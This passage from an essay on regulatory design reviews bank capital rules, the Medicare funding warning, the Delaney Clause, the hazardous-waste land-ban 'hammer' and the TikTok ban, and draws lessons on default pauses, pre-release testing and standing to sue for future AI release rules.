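Silicon Valley Bank never came near the 2 per cent line. At the end of 2022 it reported a leverage ratio, its main capital divided by its assets, of about 8 per cent, above the 5 per cent required for the top class. But rising interest rates had reduced the market value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its parent company's equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave that loss out of its ratio. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators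 closed the bank the next day. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion.

Supervisors' discretion did no better at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve later found that its supervisors had 31 outstanding criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks, but had been too slow to force it to act. The bank's failure is strong evidence against relying on one reported number, but it gives little support for leaving the decision to officials.

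The 1991 law also requires a review when a failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now $50 million. An inspector general must find out why the loss occurred and publish a report within six months. The review comes too late to prevent the loss, but it does not depend on an official choosing to investigate.

### The Medicare warning that Congress set aside

Payroll taxes, premiums and general tax revenue fund Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Under a 2003 law, the programme's trustees must estimate each year whether general revenue will pay for more than 45 per cent of spending in the current year or any of the next six. If they project this in two consecutive reports, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose legislation within 15 days of sending Congress the next budget, and Congress has special procedures for considering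 it quickly.

The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal in February 2008, as the law required. In July the House of Representatives voted to suspend the special procedures for the rest of that Congress, and Congress passed no law in response. The trustees issued warnings every year until 2013, and again from 2018, but later presidents did not send the required proposals. Administrations have treated the duty as advisory, because the Constitution lets the president decide which measures to recommend to Congress.

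Ignoring the warning broke no promise to a court and brought no penalty. The warning didn't change Medicare's spending or taxes, so doing nothing left every patient and doctor where they were. The special procedures were rules of the House and Senate, which either chamber can change for itself. No private citizen could sue a president for not sending a bill.

Some of the members who voted to suspend the procedures also thought the trigger measure was a bad one. It tracks where the programme's money comes from, not whether the programme can pay its bills, and Congress had raised the share of funding from general revenue by adding a drug benefit that relied mainly on that source. A weak trigger measure gives a legislature a respectable reason to abandon a rule it would rather not follow.

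### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, part of a 1958 law, barred the FDA from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960. The clause does not require the FDA to judge how large the risk is or weigh it against benefits.

In 1958, chemists could usually detect substances in food at parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less, so the clause came to cover previously undetectable traces. The FDA tried to exempt two cosmetic colourings, and estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the wording allowed no exception for trivial risks, however sensible one might be.

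The clause held in court, so its opponents went to Congress. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after a study found bladder tumours in rats. Diabetics and dieters protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. It renewed the suspension repeatedly, and scientists later concluded that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and replaced the absolute ban on them with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

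Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye, shows a different weakness in the clause, which set no deadline for withdrawing existing approvals. In 1990 the FDA found that the dye caused thyroid cancer in male rats and banned it in cosmetics, but still allowed it in sweets, cakes and medicines. Consumer and health groups filed a petition in 2022, and the agency revoked the dye's approval in January 2025. It said the law required this, even though the dye does not appear to cause cancer in people in the same way. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it.

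Something similar could happen to a fixed test score for AI models. As testers get better at drawing out a model's abilities, they will find traces of a dangerous skill in models that could never use it, and a clause with no exception for small amounts would cover all of those models.

### A waste ban that needed no decision

In 1976 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for hazardous waste within 18 months. The agency issued its main rules in 1980, about two years late. By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the agency and amended the law so that missing a deadline would have a consequence.

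The 1984 amendments phased in a ban on companies putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground. The EPA could set treatment standards for each kind of waste, and companies that met the standard could go on burying the treated remains. If the EPA did not set a standard in time, the ban took effect anyway, a provision lawyers called a "hammer".

| Date | Waste | If the EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
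| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and wastes containing dioxin | Land disposal banned |
| 8 July 1987 | A list of wastes based on California's rules | Land disposal banned above set concentrations |
| 8 August 1988 | First third of the remaining listed wastes | Disposal only at better-built sites, and only if no practical treatment existed |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | The same interim limits |
| 8 May 1990 | Final third, and anything left over | Land disposal banned |

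The EPA issued a major rule at each of these dates. It left some wastes from the first two groups under the interim limits, but completed the programme by the final deadline, when the full ban would have applied. The work was of the same kind as in 1976, with more wastes to cover, and the agency would probably have missed these dates without the threat.

The hammer gave companies that produced waste a reason to want a working regulator, as a default pause would for AI developers. Without a standard, the companies would have had nowhere to put their waste. Congress also let the agency delay a ban for up to two years where the country lacked enough treatment plants. This made the threat more believable, because companies could have expected Congress to intervene if the only possible outcome had been to close factories across the country.

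The arrangement also had a weakness, since an agency rushing to meet a deadline can write a lenient standard. Environmental groups and waste companies challenged parts of the EPA's final rule, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck some of them down, partly because they let companies dilute certain wastes that the law required them to treat. If no one had been entitled to sue, the EPA could have met its deadline with a standard that achieved little.

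### Why some rules held

| Statute | Does the main consequence need an official act? | Does the measure give early warning? | Who can go to court over inaction? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules, 1991 | Yes for closure, though some limits apply automatically | Often not | In practice, hardly anyone | Regulators mostly obeyed, but large losses continued |
| Medicare warning, 2003 | Yes | Yes, by up to six years | Nobody | One proposal in 2008, then none |
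| Delaney Clause, 1958 | Yes | Yes, but also for trivial risks | Petitioners | Courts applied it strictly, Congress made exceptions, and Red No. 3 waited 35 years |
| Hazardous waste ban, 1984 | No | Yes, because it applies before disposal | Companies and environmental groups | The EPA met the final deadline |

The most important difference is what would happen if nobody acted. In the Medicare case, inaction left everything as it was, and that is what happened, whereas in the waste case inaction would have brought a ban, and the agency did its work. Four statutes are too few to establish a general rule, and lawmakers may choose a strong default only when they are already determined to get a result. But the EPA's record supports the explanation, because the agency had missed its earlier deadlines under the same statute, when missing them had no consequences.

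A default response does not help if the measure that triggers it comes too late. Even if Congress had required regulators to close any bank on the same afternoon its capital fell to 2 per cent, Silicon Valley Bank would have reported a healthy ratio. In AI, an incident report resembles a bank's capital ratio, since some harm may already have happened by the time it arrives. A capability test before release resembles an animal test under the Delaney Clause. The earlier measure produces more false alarms, as the Delaney Clause did, so it suits a mild response.

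A rule also needs somebody outside the government who can go to court to enforce it. A 2024 law barred app stores from distributing TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its owner sold it. The ban took effect on that date, and Apple and Google removed the app. On 20 January President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the order several times that year. The app returned to the stores on 13 February, after the government assured the companies that they would not face penalties. Nobody could ask a court to make the app stores obey the law except the Attorney General.

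Unlike the waste ban, the TikTok law and the saccharin ban would each have taken a popular product away from people already using it, about 170 million of them in TikTok's case. Politicians could easily see that loss and found it hard to defend. An AI rule would face the same pressure if it applied after release, when a model might have hundreds of millions of users. A rule that applied before release would disappoint the developer and its investors, but no one would yet have built a business on the model.

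Congress could combine these features for the invented developer. It might give an agency until 1 January 2028 to publish a standard for safeguards against hacking. From that date, no company could release a model at the highest cyber level unless the model met the published standard, so if the agency had not published one, no company could release such a model. The law would also have to say how much time the agency could add if good safeguards did not yet exist. Otherwise Congress might feel obliged to suspend the whole rule in the first difficult case.

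The right to sue would be harder to draft for AI than for waste. People who live near a landfill can usually show that polluted water threatens them, but few people can show that an unreleased AI model threatens them in particular. The Supreme Court does not let Congress give everyone a right to sue over a general grievance. A developer that had paid for safeguards would have a better claim, because a competitor that skipped them could sell its model earlier and more cheaply. A company whose systems an earlier model had broken into would also have a better claim if it could show that the new model was likely to do the same.
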